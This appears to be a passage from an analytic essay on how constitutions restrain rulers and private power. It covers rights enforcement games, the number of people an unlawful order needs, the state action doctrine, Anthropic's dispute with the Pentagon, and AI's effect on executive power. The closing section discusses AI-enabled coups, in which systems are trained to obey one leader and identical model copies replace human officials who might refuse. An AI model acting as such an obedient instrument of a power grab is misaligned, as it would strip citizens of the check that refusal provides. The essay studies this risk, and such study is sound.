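Under this arrangement, B loses 1 now by helping A but is safe afterwards. If B complies instead, it gains 1 now but loses 6 in every later round. Helping A is worthwhile when 6d/(1 − d) is at least 2, where d is B's discount factor. This holds when d is at least 0.25, so even a rather impatient group should defend its rival's rights.

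But other outcomes are equally stable. If everybody expects the ruler to keep robbing A and B to keep accepting its share, nobody gains by acting differently. Mutual defence is possible if the groups are patient, but neither group can conclude from patience alone that the other has chosen it.

Cason and Mui noticed a further difficulty. The ruler also remembers, so he can reward B for staying quiet and make B the next victim if it resists. In their experiments he often did. In eight-round games where the ruler violated somebody's rights in at least six rounds, he turned on the favoured player in 8 of the 9 cases where only that player had resisted in the first round, and in 10 of the 13 where both players had.

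Repeated play reduced violations compared with single encounters, but rulers still tried to divide the two citizens at least half the time. In one set of sessions, the experimenters shuffled the players' labels after every round so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted before. Favoured citizens then became significantly more likely to resist. Private messages between the citizens also reduced violations substantially, even though they were only non-binding statements of intent. The favoured citizen's message mattered most, since the victim already had a reason to resist.

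The experiments give a practical reason to protect secret ballots and private communication, although a student who loses a few dollars by resisting risks far less than a citizen who may go to prison. They also count against a design that relies entirely on self-interest, because some favoured players resisted even in single encounters, where they could only lose money by it. Cason and Mui suggest that some people dislike seeing a ruler profit from mistreating others.

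### How a written rule helps

Two groups that are willing to defend each other must still agree on when to do so. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Gillian Hadfield and Weingast argue that people who enforce rules without a central authority need a shared standard of what deserves punishment. Suppose that under a vague rule each group independently recognises a violation 60 per cent of the time. Both then recognise it only 36 per cent of the time, and often one group resists alone and suffers for it. If a clear rule raises each group's rate to 95 per cent, both recognise the violation about 90 per cent of the time.

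This is the best explanation for why a written constitution can matter to people with guns. A two-term limit, for example, gives everybody the same date on which to object. But the limit does not change the numbers in the table. B can recognise the violation and still take the money if B expects to remain the favourite for ever.

Levinson finds this pattern in how Americans use their Constitution. Hardly anyone disputes how long a senator serves or how old a president must be, because most people care more about having a settled answer than about which answer it is. When the stakes are higher, politicians and judges find ways to interpret even fairly clear wording to suit themselves. He quotes the legal scholar David Strauss's remark that "the text matters most for the least important questions". Presidential term limits are a partial exception, since even presidents determined to stay in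 office usually changed the text or got a court to reinterpret it instead of ignoring it.

### Why losers accept the rules

A constitution also needs the consent of people who keep losing under it, some of whom may be able to fight. Levinson draws on research about repeated games to explain why they might choose not to fight. A party that loses an election can hope to win a later one, and it would rather win in a country that has not had a civil war.

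As an invented example, suppose a party has just lost an election, values each term in office at 10, and has a discount factor of 0.9 per term. If it tries to seize power, it has a 40 per cent chance of holding office for good, which would be worth 100, but fighting would reduce its payoff by 20. The attempt is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. Holding office in every term after this one would be worth 90, so stepping down is worth 45 if the party expects to win half of the later elections. Since 45 is more than 20, it should step down.

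If the losing party expects to win only one election in ten, stepping down is worth 9 and fighting is worth more. The two are worth the same when its chance of winning is about 22 per cent. A winner who rigs the next election, or changes the rules so that the other side cannot return to power, therefore weakens the losers' reason to obey as well as his own.

Levinson adds that people accept institutions more readily than particular decisions because an institution makes many decisions, and nobody knows in advance what all of them will be. He gives the example of a divided university faculty that could not agree on any single appointment but may still accept an appointments committee, because each side expects to get some of the people it wants and both would suffer from endless fighting. People also invest in the system they have. Parties organise around its elections and lobbyists learn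 how its agencies work, so they would lose something if it changed.

The Anti-Federalists accepted the US Constitution quickly once it was in force, because they preferred a bad law to no law and found that they could win power under it. They did so in 1800, in alliance with disaffected Federalists, including James Madison. After the election of 1860, however, Southern leaders decided that a war would harm them less than giving up slavery. Many losers had accepted the Constitution for seventy years, but it could not settle a dispute in which one side found losing intolerable.

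These forces protect bad arrangements as well as good ones. Levinson's example is the US Senate, where small states have as many votes as large ones. Few of the original reasons for equal representation still apply, but it has powerful beneficiaries and would be extremely hard to replace.

The legal scholar Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, objects that Levinson leaves out morality. Some people obey a constitution because they think they ought to accept the community's judgement about the public good. That is surely true of some officials, and Hume's "opinion of right" allowed for it. Levinson would answer that moral people also break constitutions. Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union ahead of the limits on his office, and many Americans still think he was right. A sense of duty supports the rules most reliably when the rules don't conflict with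 anything else people care about.

### Who guards the guardians

The economist Hurwicz (2007) warned in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, against calling an arrangement self-enforcing too easily. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only his own move, and some game theorists conclude that it therefore needs no enforcement. Hurwicz replied that they have usually considered only the legal moves. A candidate who has lost an election may have no legal move better than conceding, but he could also send soldiers to seize the ballot boxes. A designer has to consider that option too and make sure it is unattractive.

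If guards are needed to prevent illegal moves, someone must watch the guards, and someone else must watch the watchers. Hurwicz saw several ways to avoid an endless chain. One is a circle, in which the first guard watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Another is an election, since voters can dismiss the officials who supervise the police. He also believed that a few people in authority, whom he called "intervenors", are honest and willing to act against those who are not.

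Ambition can also lead officials to enforce the rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own superiors. Senior judicial officials arranged a sting operation and prosecuted those involved. They did not have to be exceptionally virtuous to do this, because the prosecutions helped their careers and protected them from blame.

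The circle is weak because the three guards can agree to share the treasure. Dividing a budget between two bodies has the same weakness, as does Madison's reliance on rivalry between the branches. Voters cannot collude so easily, but they depend on the people who count the votes. Bandeira (2024) models when a written constitution can restrain a leader who can bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce it. A drafter should therefore prefer guardians who are paid by different sources, have different ambitions, and would be expensive to bribe all at once.

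### How many people an unlawful order needs

A ruler can also fail because he needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to help, delay, or disclose what he is doing. This limit on his power is the cooperation constraint, and it depends heavily on how many of them he needs.

Suppose an unlawful order needs n people, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing or disclosing it, and a single refusal or disclosure is enough to stop it. The order then goes through with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about 73 per cent for 3 people and 12 per cent for 20.

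| People needed | Order goes through if each has a 10% chance of stopping it | Order goes through if each has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 94% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% |

A plot that needs a hundred people will probably fail even if 98 out of every 100 would go along with it, so nobody has to be especially brave for it to fail. The ruler's best response is to need fewer people or to choose them more carefully.

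On 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon disputed this account. The 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

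People do not really decide independently, which greatly changes the result. Suppose half of all rulers command a thoroughly indoctrinated service in which nobody ever refuses, while in the other services each person has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. The average is still 10 per cent, but an order that needs 20 people now goes through about 51 per cent of the time instead of 12, because the indoctrinated services carry it out however many people it needs. Rulers who promote only loyal officers are trying to create such a service.

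Fear has a similar effect, because it depends on what Hume called the presumed opinion of others. A soldier who would gladly refuse an order along with his whole unit may obey it if he thinks he will be the only one to refuse. If the others reason the same way, they will all obey an order that none of them supports.

A ruler may also be able to replace people who refuse. If each of the 20 has a substitute who is just as likely to refuse, a post stays empty only if both refuse. The chance of that is 1 per cent for each post, so the order goes through 82 per cent of the time. Disclosure is harder to undo, because no substitute can take back what a clerk has already told a newspaper. Many people may also not know they are taking part in anything unlawful, especially if each sees only a small piece of the work.

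Disobedience can cascade against a ruler, because a first refusal to follow orders makes a second one safer. In Romania in December 1989, soldiers fired on protesters for several days. On 22 December the army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled by helicopter. An outsider looking at the army a week earlier would have badly underestimated the chance of refusal. Because refusal can spread so suddenly, it is hard for a ruler or a constitution's drafter to judge in advance how much it will constrain the ruler.

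### Rights with organisations behind them

If the difficulty is getting people to act together, rights should be safer when the people who use them already belong to an organisation. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested this in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). They distinguished rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming political parties, joining unions and practising a religion, from rights mostly exercised alone, such as free speech and freedom from torture. A union has a strong interest in defending the right to unionise, and has members, money and lawyers, while victims of torture may never meet each other.

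In an earlier article from 2016, Chilton and Versteeg compared six political rights in the constitutions of 186 countries with how governments behaved. Countries whose constitutions contained the organisational rights tended to respect them better, but the individual rights showed no such association. The book added survey experiments and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia.

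The main objection is that countries do not choose their constitutional rights at random. A strong union movement may get the right to unionise into the constitution and also make the government respect it, in which case the clause might contribute little. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it, because nobody has a good measure of how strong every country's unions and churches were when it wrote its constitution. The distinction between the two kinds of right is also sometimes unclear, since newspapers are organisations with an obvious interest in free speech.

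The finding still fits the theory well, and it qualifies a view that goes back to Madison. Levinson thinks it plausible that the structure of a government, such as its elections and its two chambers, lasts better than a list of rights, though he says nobody has demonstrated this thoroughly. Chilton and Versteeg's evidence suggests that some rights share this advantage, because they help create the groups that defend them. A drafter who expects bad rulers might therefore protect parties, unions and churches first, and rely on them to speak up for people who have no organisation of their own. These groups will not always do so, since a ruler can favour a particular church or union.

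Chilton and Versteeg describe even the organisational rights as speed bumps, which slow a determined government but do not stop it. In Myanmar, the National League for Democracy, one of the best-organised parties in Asia, won a large majority in November 2020, and the army seized power the following February. Thousands of soldiers and police deserted, but most obeyed their commanders. In 2023 the army's election commission dissolved the party.

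## Constitutional limits that bind states but not private power

Parties, churches, unions and companies can resist a ruler because they are organised, but being organised also gives them power over their own members, workers and customers. Most constitutions do little to limit that power. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts Congress ("Congress shall make no law") and the Fourteenth restricts the states ("No State shall"), so neither stops a private employer from firing a worker for a political opinion.

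It makes sense to aim a constitution at the state, because a legislature can restrain an abusive landlord or employer with an ordinary statute but could repeal one that restrained the legislature itself. Governments also tax, imprison and wage war, and most people cannot easily leave them. This reasoning assumes that lawmakers are willing and able to control private power, which the British Parliament for a long time was not.

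### A company that governed

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave its London merchants a monopoly of English trade with Asia. The Company's army later defeated the Mughal emperor, who in 1765 granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company now governed millions of people, but its directors answered to shareholders who wanted dividends. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of Bengal's population. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor there, reported in 1772 that the Company had nevertheless collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768.

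Parliament stepped in when the Company ran short of money and asked for a loan. An act of 1773 created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta, and another in 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a large rebellion. By then the Company had governed Bengal for over ninety years. The transfer gave control to London and left Indians without a vote.

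Some of the East India Company's men came home rich and bought seats in Parliament. Politicians also wanted to use the Company. In 1783 Charles James Fox introduced a bill to put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament, and his opponents warned that ministers would use its well-paid jobs to buy support at home. George III let the Lords know that he would treat anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy, and they rejected it.

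### How American courts draw the line

In 1875 the US Congress banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. The Supreme Court struck down the ban by eight votes to one in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883). Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that "individual invasion of individual rights" was not the subject of the Fourteenth Amendment. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that railways and inns had special legal duties to the public and therefore performed some of the state's functions.

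The state action doctrine, the rule that most constitutional rights bind government and not private parties, originates in the Supreme Court's 1883 ruling in the Civil Rights Cases. The Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids slavery, is an exception because it binds everyone. The ruling also stopped Congress from using the Fourteenth Amendment to ban racial discrimination by private businesses such as inns. Ordinary law can deal with private abuse, but Black Americans waited 81 years for Congress to pass another general ban, which it did in 1964 under its power over interstate commerce.

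The Court later found state action in Chickasaw, Alabama, which looked like any other town except that a shipbuilding company owned its streets and paid its policeman. He arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for handing out religious literature on the sidewalk. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) the Court reversed her trespass conviction, holding that a company that runs a whole town must respect free speech there.

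*Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) concerned a Black family who bought a house in St Louis despite an agreement among the neighbours to exclude Black residents. The Court held that the agreement itself was lawful, but that a judge who enforced it acted for the state. Taken literally, this reasoning would make almost every contract or property dispute a constitutional one, since courts enforce contracts and property rights. Later judges have mostly confined the ruling to racial discrimination.

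Suppose a large video platform bans a woman because her films criticise it. The nearest Supreme Court case is *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run the public access channels on a cable system, and state rules required it to accept programmes on a first-come, first-served basis. Two producers made a film criticising the non-profit, which then suspended them. The Court held, five to four, that they had no First Amendment claim.

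Under *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a government licence, contract, monopoly or heavy regulation does not make a private body a state actor. It can become one by performing a function that only governments have traditionally performed, such as running elections or a company town. Hosting other people's speech is not such a function. It can also become one if the government compels its decision or acts jointly with it.

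The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* argues that the Supreme Court's decision in that case serves neither of the purposes the Court has given for requiring state action. The criticism is strong on these facts because the city secured the channels for the public and then chose the organisation that ran them. Under the decision, a government could avoid its constitutional duties by hiring a contractor.

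The woman's case is weaker than the producers', since no city chose the platform. Goldman and Whitney (2019), in *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors*, note that people blocked by social media companies were already filing many such claims, and that *Halleck* reinforced the companies' editorial freedom. The platform's size would not help her. The Court extended *Marsh* to a shopping centre in 1968 but had abandoned that extension by 1976.

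A woman banned from a social media platform could not rely on *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), which barred courts from enforcing racially restrictive covenants, because the platform can close her account without a court's help. The company that owned the town of Chickasaw, Alabama, needed a policeman and a court to remove Grace Marsh, who was distributing religious literature there. The banned woman would have a constitutional claim if an official had forced the platform to ban her, but she would have to prove it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to sue because they could not show that federal pressure was likely to cause the removal of their posts.

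A state might try to pass a law to help her. In 2021, Texas and Florida limited how large platforms could moderate content, and Texas prohibited them from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not analysed the laws properly. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the First Amendment protects platforms when they create what she called "expressive products". So the Constitution does not protect the woman from the platform, and it may also stop a state from doing so.

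Readers disagree about how far *Moody v. NetChoice* protects content moderation. The industry group Chamber of Progress claims in *SCOTUS says content moderation protected by First Amendment* (2024) that the ruling defeats the argument for treating platforms as common carriers, which must serve everybody. McBrien thinks, in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024), that the Court signalled protection only for decisions that enforce a platform's content guidelines. On his reading, a platform would have more trouble defending a ban that punished a critic who had broken none of its rules.

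### Constitutional rights between private parties

The woman would have a better chance in a country that recognises horizontal effect, where constitutional rights apply between private parties, either directly or through the way courts interpret private law. Germany mainly takes the second approach. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. Film companies won an injunction against Lüth under a civil-code rule that prohibits deliberately harming others in a way that offends good morals.

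The Federal Constitutional Court overturned the injunction in 1958. It said that basic rights are mainly defences against the state, but that they also express values that must guide how courts interpret all law. It therefore held that the Hamburg judges should have considered Lüth's freedom of expression before deciding that his boycott was immoral.

Under *Lüth*, a person still needs a claim or defence in ordinary private law, such as a contract. If the civil courts ignore a constitutional right, the Constitutional Court can set their judgment aside, but it does not order the other party to pay damages for violating the constitution. Private-law claims can still protect users of a platform. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court ruled that Facebook could forbid speech that the criminal law allows, but that its terms must give users notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Facebook's terms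 did not, so it had to restore the posts it had deleted.

The text of South Africa's constitution goes further. Under section 8(2), a right binds a private person or company "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. Where no statute gives effect to the right, section 8(3) requires courts to apply or develop the common law. A claimant can therefore argue that the company itself owes a constitutional duty.

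Two brothers successfully relied on South Africa's Constitution against Pridwin, a private primary school in Johannesburg that had cancelled their places because of their father's behaviour at sports matches. In 2020 the Constitutional Court held that the school should have respected the boys' right to basic education and considered their interests before it acted. They had already moved to another school, so the court only declared that Pridwin had acted unlawfully.

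The two systems differ less in practice than in their texts. In *Khumalo v. Holomisa* (2002), South Africa's Constitutional Court accepted that freedom of expression bound the private parties in a defamation case, but it left the common law unchanged. The banned woman would first have to persuade a court that the right binds a platform, which has its own freedom to decide what it publishes.

Judges who apply constitutional rights between private parties have to weigh one person's freedom against another's, and the worry is that even a dinner invitation could become a constitutional dispute. German judges address this by considering how much an exclusion matters. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against a football fan who had challenged his exclusion, but it held that the organiser of a large event open to the public must have an objective reason to exclude someone and must normally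 hear that person first.

### Ordinary law as a substitute

Most legal systems rely on statutes to restrain private power. Each statute protects people in a particular relationship with a company, so nearly all of them may exclude the banned woman.

| Law | People it mainly protects | What the banned woman could get |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Rivals and customers of a dominant company | Little, unless the ban also harms competition |
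| Corporate law | Shareholders | Nothing, unless she owns shares |
| Labour law | Workers | Nothing, unless she works for the platform |
| Common-carrier duties | Anyone who needs a service such as a telephone line | Service on equal terms, if courts let a state impose the duty on platforms |
| EU Digital Services Act | Users of online services in the EU | Reasons, an internal complaint and access to an outside dispute body |

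Competition law comes closest to the constitutional tradition, because it is meant to prevent anyone from gaining too much power. Senator John Sherman, who sponsored the first American antitrust act in 1890, compared a monopolist to a king. But enforcement is slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020 and won in August 2024. A year later the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

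Corporate law makes managers answer to shareholders, but this does little to constrain a founder who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. In Germany, workers elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. American labour law protects workers who organise, but most private employers can dismiss people for any reason that no statute or contract forbids.

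The Digital Services Act comes closest to giving users procedural rights. The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and it fined X €120 million in December 2025. The Commission both investigates these platforms and decides whether to fine them. That combination would have troubled Montesquieu, though a company can appeal to the EU's courts. All these protections are also easier to repeal than a constitution, and the companies they restrain can lobby for repeal.

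### Whether firms are governments

The American lawyer Adolf Berle thought that constitutional limits should apply directly to some companies. In "Constitutional Limitations on Corporate Activity" (1952), he argued that a corporation owes its existence to the state, and that one with enough economic power to invade people's rights should face the same limits as the state. Since even a small incorporated business has a charter, only economic power can distinguish the corporations that should face these limits, and Berle's theory needs a way to measure when a corporation has enough of it.

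In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson writes that government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and punish disobedience. A government is private if those who must obey it have no say in it and cannot hold it to account. She thinks most American workplaces fit this description, since an employer can search workers' bags, punish them for what they say at home and dismiss them without a hearing. She is particularly interested in giving workers a voice in how firms are run, as German law does.

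Liberals reply that the line between state and private power protects freedom. A church can choose a minister who shares its faith, and a newspaper can refuse its critics' articles, because neither has to be neutral the way a government does. If judges enforced constitutional rights against every association, the state would supervise all of them, and a bad ruler would inherit that power.

They also argue that people can leave a firm. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote in 1972 that an employer has no more power over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, because the employer, like the customer, can only stop dealing with the other person. Tyler Cowen, whose reply to Anderson appears in her book, added that competition for workers limits abuse, and that firms often restrict one employee's speech to protect the others.

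An employer's power over a worker depends on how much she would lose by quitting. Suppose she would need two months to find an equally good job. She is better off staying unless her employer's mistreatment is worse for her than losing about two months' pay. If her contract bars her from working for a competitor for a year, and she has no other trade, she would lose closer to twelve months' pay. Evan Starr and colleagues estimated that nearly one in five American workers had a noncompete clause in 2014.

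The grocer comparison therefore fits a skilled worker in a large city much better than a resident of Chickasaw, whose employer might also own her house and street. The liberal argument is a good reason not to put every firm under the constitution, but a weak reason to reject stricter duties for firms that people cannot afford to leave.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A private company can also restrict how a government uses its product. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

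The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the company's reasons. Anthropic thought that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's abilities in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

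Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military.

Like a soldier or official who refuses an order, Anthropic withheld something the government wanted for purposes the company thought dangerous. But nobody elected Amodei, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues more moderately that the military faces real uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Worst-case design has to cover suppliers too, since a different company might keep such control to help a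 politician it favoured.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. The 2010 statute behind this label concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems, and she held that Anthropic did not fit it. She also found no legal authority for the order to contractors, which she called a "secondary boycott".

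On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a 2018 law that designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic cannot change a model that the military has already installed, but it trains each new version. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

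The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The appeals judges, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still received a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. They concluded that the refused contract term had caused the exclusion. But Anthropic's usage limits were also years old, and Amodei refused the term and criticised the government's position in the same public statement, so the timing does not show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the exclusion. In a memorandum of 2 March, the department wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is better evidence, and it supports Lin's finding.

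Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the government can use its buying power to control its suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

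Even a complete victory in court would leave Anthropic with limited power over the military. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers, and its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The competition that protects customers from a firm also lets a government switch suppliers when the firm refuses its demands.

### Export controls as a licence to publish

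In June 2026 the government restricted what Anthropic could offer to customers outside the government. An executive order that month let the government examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before their release, under a "voluntary framework". The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the episode as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5.

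Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

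The government has a serious reason to look at these models before release, since a company that profits from a dangerous product is a poor judge of its risks. But it holds this power without a licensing law, although members of Congress have proposed several, and companies cannot read the rules they are supposed to follow. An official could delay a critic's model and approve a friend's, and outsiders could not tell whether the reason was safety. A favoured company could also use its access to officials to shape rules that keep its rivals out.

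Courts may be too slow to help. The challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs took ten months to reach a Supreme Court ruling. The June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, but even in that time a rival may release a better model. A company in that position has good reason to give officials what they want instead of suing.

Under the state action doctrine, a foreigner living in the United States who lost access to Claude because of the June order could at least bring a constitutional claim against the government. The same person would have no constitutional claim if Anthropic had cut off their access for its own reasons.

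## What happens when officeholders need fewer people to carry out orders

A president who hands work to AI systems depends less on people who might refuse it, delay it or tell a newspaper about it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that this dependence has limited American presidents more than the Constitution has.

In 1952 President Harry Truman predicted that when his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, gave orders from the Oval Office, "nothing will happen". A president has nearly 3 million employees and cannot know what most of them are doing. Some delay or misread instructions they dislike, and many never find out what the president wants.

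### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could remove such practical limits. He is writing about the AI of 2025 and the next few years, not systems that outperform people at everything.

Rozenshtein begins with emergencies, when presidents claim extra powers under both the Constitution and statutes, and courts often defer to them. Courts deferred on Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and the internment of Japanese Americans. In his account, the main limit on these powers was that emergencies were rare and temporary. AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make the threat permanent, and automated surveillance set up in one crisis could keep running after it ended.

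This is probably his weakest argument. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force when he gave the lecture, and AI had little to do with them. One of his examples of emergency power was President Trump's tariffs, which the Supreme Court struck down four months later.

Governments have never had enough investigators and prosecutors to punish every offence, so officials choose which cases to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to act. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". If AI could find every visa overstay and prepare the paperwork, a president could argue that this clause allows or even requires him to pursue them all.

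Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases. If an offence carries a fine of $5,000 and officials catch one offender in 50, offenders pay $100 on average. If officials use AI to catch all of them, the average rises to $5,000, although Congress has not changed the law.

A president who wanted to abuse this power would probably enforce the law selectively. If he knew about every violation, he could pursue his opponents' and overlook his friends'. A defendant who challenged this in court would have to prove that the government had singled him out for a forbidden reason, such as his opinions.

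Rozenshtein's third mechanism concerns what citizens hear. A White House used to need more writers to send more messages, but AI can write a different message for each voter at almost no cost. Under the government speech doctrine, the First Amendment does not restrict what the government says, and no court has limited how much it may say. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and generates personalised replies.

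He imagines an American president using such a system during a scandal, putting out fake crime statistics and persuading social media companies to bury news of court rulings. The doctrine would not cover all of this, since officials are not allowed to force a platform to suppress speech. People may also ignore a flood of messages.

Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI in national security, because nobody can fully explain how the AI reached its decision and official secrecy hides the decision from outsiders. Human commanders take time to decide and can answer questions afterwards, but an automated system may finish an operation before anyone can object. Courts treat many military decisions as political questions that they cannot judge, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence.

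In Rozenshtein's example, a military system responds to a foreign intrusion into the power grid by disabling the other country's networks within minutes, and the president learns of it only afterward. Here too she has lost control, in this case to the people who wrote the system's standing instructions. The example is therefore better evidence that oversight weakens than that the president becomes more powerful.

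The fifth mechanism would give the president more control over the bureaucracy. Developers could train a model on his speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would check their decisions against it. Staff would show him a sample of its answers from time to time so he could correct it. The model could then supply a position for him on matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits or organic food labels.

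The legal basis is the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president. The Supreme Court went a long way towards adopting it in *Trump v. Slaughter*, eight months after the lecture. The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision may also affect civil servants' job protections. The government had already begun to weaken some of these. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a February 2026 rule that created a class of career posts whose holders can be dismissed at will. An official in such a post would risk dismissal by ignoring the president's model.

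There has been one crude attempt at something similar. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team set up to cut costs, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. DOGE later asked employees to list what they had done that week. Federal workers have little privacy in their work email, so the Fourth Amendment would rarely prevent this kind of monitoring. Meta could not prevent it either, because anyone can download and run an openly released model like Llama 2. Anthropic, by contrast, could at least try to refuse the Pentagon.

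In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation between the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Alan Rozenshtein, Goldsmith doubted that an AI model could reliably learn a president's preferences. Trump, for example, had said that he would not have wanted a second strike on a boat that American forces attacked in September 2025, and a model might not have known that. Rozenshtein admitted that Trump's preferences are unstable and that a model would help least with such prominent decisions. He expected it to matter more in routine work that no political appointee examines. He also settled for the narrower claim that even a 10 per cent stronger executive would be a very big change, which is much easier to defend than a claim of perfect control.

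### Who AI systems might be loyal to

Rozenshtein's president still has human employees. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen if AI replaced most of those employees. They describe three risk factors that could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They were writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, which they said was far beyond the systems of April 2025.

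Even a dictator has to earn and keep the loyalty of soldiers and officials, but developers could build AI systems that do the same work and obey a single leader. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, because people would scrutinise systems meant for the army or the civil service. But a head of state has authority over both, so a demand for obedient systems may sound reasonable, especially in wartime. Developers might also train a system to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority if they conflict.

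Copies of one AI model do not make independent decisions. If 20 people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping an unlawful order, it goes through about 12 per cent of the time. If 20 copies of a model had the same 10 per cent chance but always decided alike, it would go through 90 per cent of the time. This uniformity would help if developers had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, because every copy would refuse.

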